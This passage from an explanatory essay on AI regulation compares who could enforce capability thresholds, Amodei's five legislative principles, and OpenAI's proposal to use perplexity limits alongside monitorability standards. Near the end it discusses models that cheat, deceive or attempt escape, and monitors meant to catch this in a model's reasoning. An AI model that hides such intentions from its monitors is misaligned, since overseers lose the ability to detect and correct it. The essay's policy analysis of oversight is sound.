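| An outside auditor | What the company provides for the audit | None, unless a law or contract grants it | The company may choose and pay the auditor |
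| An embedded evaluator | In principle, what an employee sees | None, unless a law or contract grants it | The company can narrow the access |
| A government agency | What the law makes companies report | As much as the law grants | It may be slow, short of specialists or open to political pressure |

At present, the company usually decides. OpenAI says that staff may review their safety decisions with its Safety Advisory Group, and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. This wording does not specify which decisions reach either body.

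A company can also reorganise the people who apply a threshold. If OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team, which is disputed, it did so in July, the month of the breach, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Amodei's company was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for a slower pace, and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. The objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, because a developer bears only part of the loss that a precaution would prevent.

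Embedded evaluators were meant to reduce the need for trust by working inside a company with access like an employee's. thezvi credits Anthropic and OpenAI for admitting them but says the access has fallen short of what was promised because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Even with better access, an evaluator who sees a model cross a threshold can stop it only if someone with authority has agreed beforehand to act on the finding.

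### What the law leaves to companies

California's law leaves most of the decision to the developer. Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as "trust but verify". Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so they design and carry out their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. The state does not choose the threshold, but it can act against a developer that breaks its own framework. A developer that expects to break its framework can write a less demanding one, provided it publishes a justification.

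This gives companies a reason to promise less in the document that the state can enforce. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy that most public debate is about. If the two differ, readers of the Responsible Scaling Policy may overestimate what California can enforce.

Ziosi and colleagues report that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's SB 53. They consider SB 53 unfinished and want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They defend the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later rules, much as Casper and colleagues recommend.

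The EU's code of practice goes a little further. Companies that sign it must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the current model has not reached, so that they always have a threshold ahead of them. They must also give the EU's AI Office unredacted copies of their frameworks. But each company still writes its own tiers, so the same model could cross one company's threshold and not another's.

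### A law that lets an agency stop a model

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed giving the state the power to stop a model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles for legislation:

1. Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks when they begin to train it and when they begin to use it internally, as well as before its release. They would also disclose serious incidents that their models cause.
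2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release, training or internal use through a clear procedure.
3. Independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees.
4. A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before the company could use it to improve the next generation, and the agency could extend the wait.
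5. The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a set level of capability without matching safety and security.

The Hugging Face breach exposed a gap, because safeguards required before release did not apply to an internal research model. The first two principles would close that gap. Under Amodei's scheme, OpenAI would have had to assess the model when training began, and an agency could have blocked its use inside the company.

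An agency would need less evidence to impose the waiting period than to use its other powers, because it would have to show only that a model was much more capable than its predecessors, not that it was dangerous. That makes the rule easier to apply, but it would also delay safe models. Safety work could continue during the wait.

Amodei's fifth principle is the closest to an if-then commitment, but it gives no threshold values. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power and would have a qualified agency set them. The law would apply only to companies at the frontier, and states could impose stricter rules.

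thezvi supports the principles but doubts that they would have much force as described. A company could write a risk report that satisfies the letter of the law and reveals little, and Amodei does not settle who would audit the reports or decide whether they were good enough. An agency would also face the same uncertain tests as the companies. It would have less reason to interpret them in a company's favour, but it could block a model for political reasons, so the procedure for blocking one matters a good deal.

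Anthropic is also not bound by the principles in the meantime. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi writes that Anthropic's prospectus says the company's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

### Perplexity as a shared measure

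OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Under the proposal, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI wants to base these thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations.

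Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in a long text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

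log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

If a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 50, 25 and 10 percent, its log-perplexity would be (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.30) / 3 ≈ 1.46. Its perplexity would be e^1.46, or about 4.3, so the model would be about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens. Better predictions lower perplexity, so a limit based on perplexity is the lowest value a model may have.

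On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own figures and argued for the measure. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. Progress in prediction should therefore give early notice of new abilities, including ones nobody has thought to test for.

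The published series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code kept out of training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives some of the values, and thezvi gives others. The last column converts each value into the geometric average of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
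|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, for comparison | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Microsoft measured its model on the same data, with OpenAI's permission, and placed it close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Small improvements in predicting each token add up over a long text. Over 1,000 tokens, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the correct text e^150 times as probable.

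*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the faster rate continued, a developer whose model scored 0.76 would reach 0.70 in under five months. At the older rate, it would take more than two and a half years.

The size of the safety buffer depends on which rate is used. Suppose the limit is 0.70 and the developer needs nine months to test its models and build safeguards, as in the earlier example. It would have to start work at about 0.82 at the faster rate, close to the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, but could wait until about 0.72 at the older rate. The faster rate is estimated from only a few months of models, and thezvi mentions a concern that the bend in the curve could be a measurement artefact because the sample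 of code is small.

### Would a perplexity limit have given good warnings?

The record is mixed. Perplexity began to fall faster around February 2026, the month OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity. A company tracking perplexity would have had a sign of rising danger at about the right time.

A trigger based on perplexity alone would have been late in biology and given hardly any warning. As thezvi observes, perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In that period, o3 outscored most expert virologists on troubleshooting questions, and OpenAI applied its "High" designation for biology to ChatGPT agent. These gains came mostly from later stages of training and from reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers.

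Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and three others in passages of his essay quoted by Mint's *Explained*. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but does not reduce its perplexity. Perplexity also does not correspond directly to any task people care about. It is hard to compare across companies because they use different data. Nobody knows the lowest perplexity a perfect predictor could reach, because some text is inherently unpredictable.

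The limits are hard to space because the floor is unknown. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but a third if it were 0.50. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger leaps in ability. If so, equally spaced limits would allow a bigger leap in ability each time.

Companies are difficult to compare partly because they divide text into tokens in different ways, which affects log-perplexity. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests reporting bits per byte instead. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte text equally well, with a total loss of 200, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their log-perplexities would be 0.80 and 1.00, but both would score 0.29 bits per byte.

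A company could still manipulate the figure in some ways. Companies usually want their models to look strong, but a perplexity limit would give them a reason to aim for higher perplexity. A company could train the base model on less code, which would raise its perplexity on a sample of code, and then teach the missing skills in later training. To catch this, a regulator would need to measure perplexity on several kinds of text kept secret from developers, and also test the finished model's capabilities.

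PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports another objection, from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy. Suppose one model assigns the correct token a 55 percent probability four times in a row. Its top guess is right every time, and its log-perplexity is 0.60. A second model assigns the correct token 90 percent three times and 20 percent once, when it gives a wrong token a higher probability. Its log-perplexity is lower, at 0.48, even though one of its four top guesses is wrong.

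These objections weaken the case for using perplexity to measure danger more than the case for using it to decide when to pause and investigate. Pachocki says he does not know what abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, so he can't offer a threat model like those behind biological thresholds. A perplexity limit in that range would work like an alert threshold, set where past experience suggests that surprises are likely. Developers could also apply it early, since they can measure a base model before most of the training that turns it into an agent. Perplexity also avoids the dispute over cheating that gave GPT-5.6 Sol three different time horizons, because a tester only has to look up probabilities.

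### What a company would have to show

OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability. In its November account of its safeguards, it defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that has the same intention but doesn't write it down. The proposal therefore pairs a measure of danger with a measure of protection, as Campos, Papadatos and colleagues recommend.

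Neither measure has a numerical threshold yet. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date, and OpenAI's statement of 30 November added neither. A usable rule might bar a company from training a model below 0.70 until its monitors catch 95 percent of staged attempts to escape or deceive. Someone would have to choose both numbers, run the staged attempts, and decide whether they were realistic.

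OpenAI does not name a body to revise thresholds. It says society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, and asks developers to agree on standards in the meantime. Amodei would give the decision to an agency but has not said what it should measure. An agency could combine the two proposals by holding the secret texts, setting the limit and checking the monitors. thezvi reports that Anthropic prefers capability evaluations to perplexity but has not named a specific alternative, and that securities rules may prevent it from publishing its own figures before 14 December.

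Time matters here because AI may soon contribute to its own development. In *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Kanchwala reports Pachocki's warning that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027. Until there is a common limit, each company decides for itself. OpenAI has published Pachocki's assurance that it will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he also believes broader intervention is necessary.

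OpenAI says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, so a common standard for monitorability would probably become harder to meet over time. A company whose new model was about to fail the standard would then have a strong reason to ask for a lower one. If the agency could relax the standard only for models whose training had not yet begun, it would be easier to tell whether the agency was correcting a mistake or yielding to companies.
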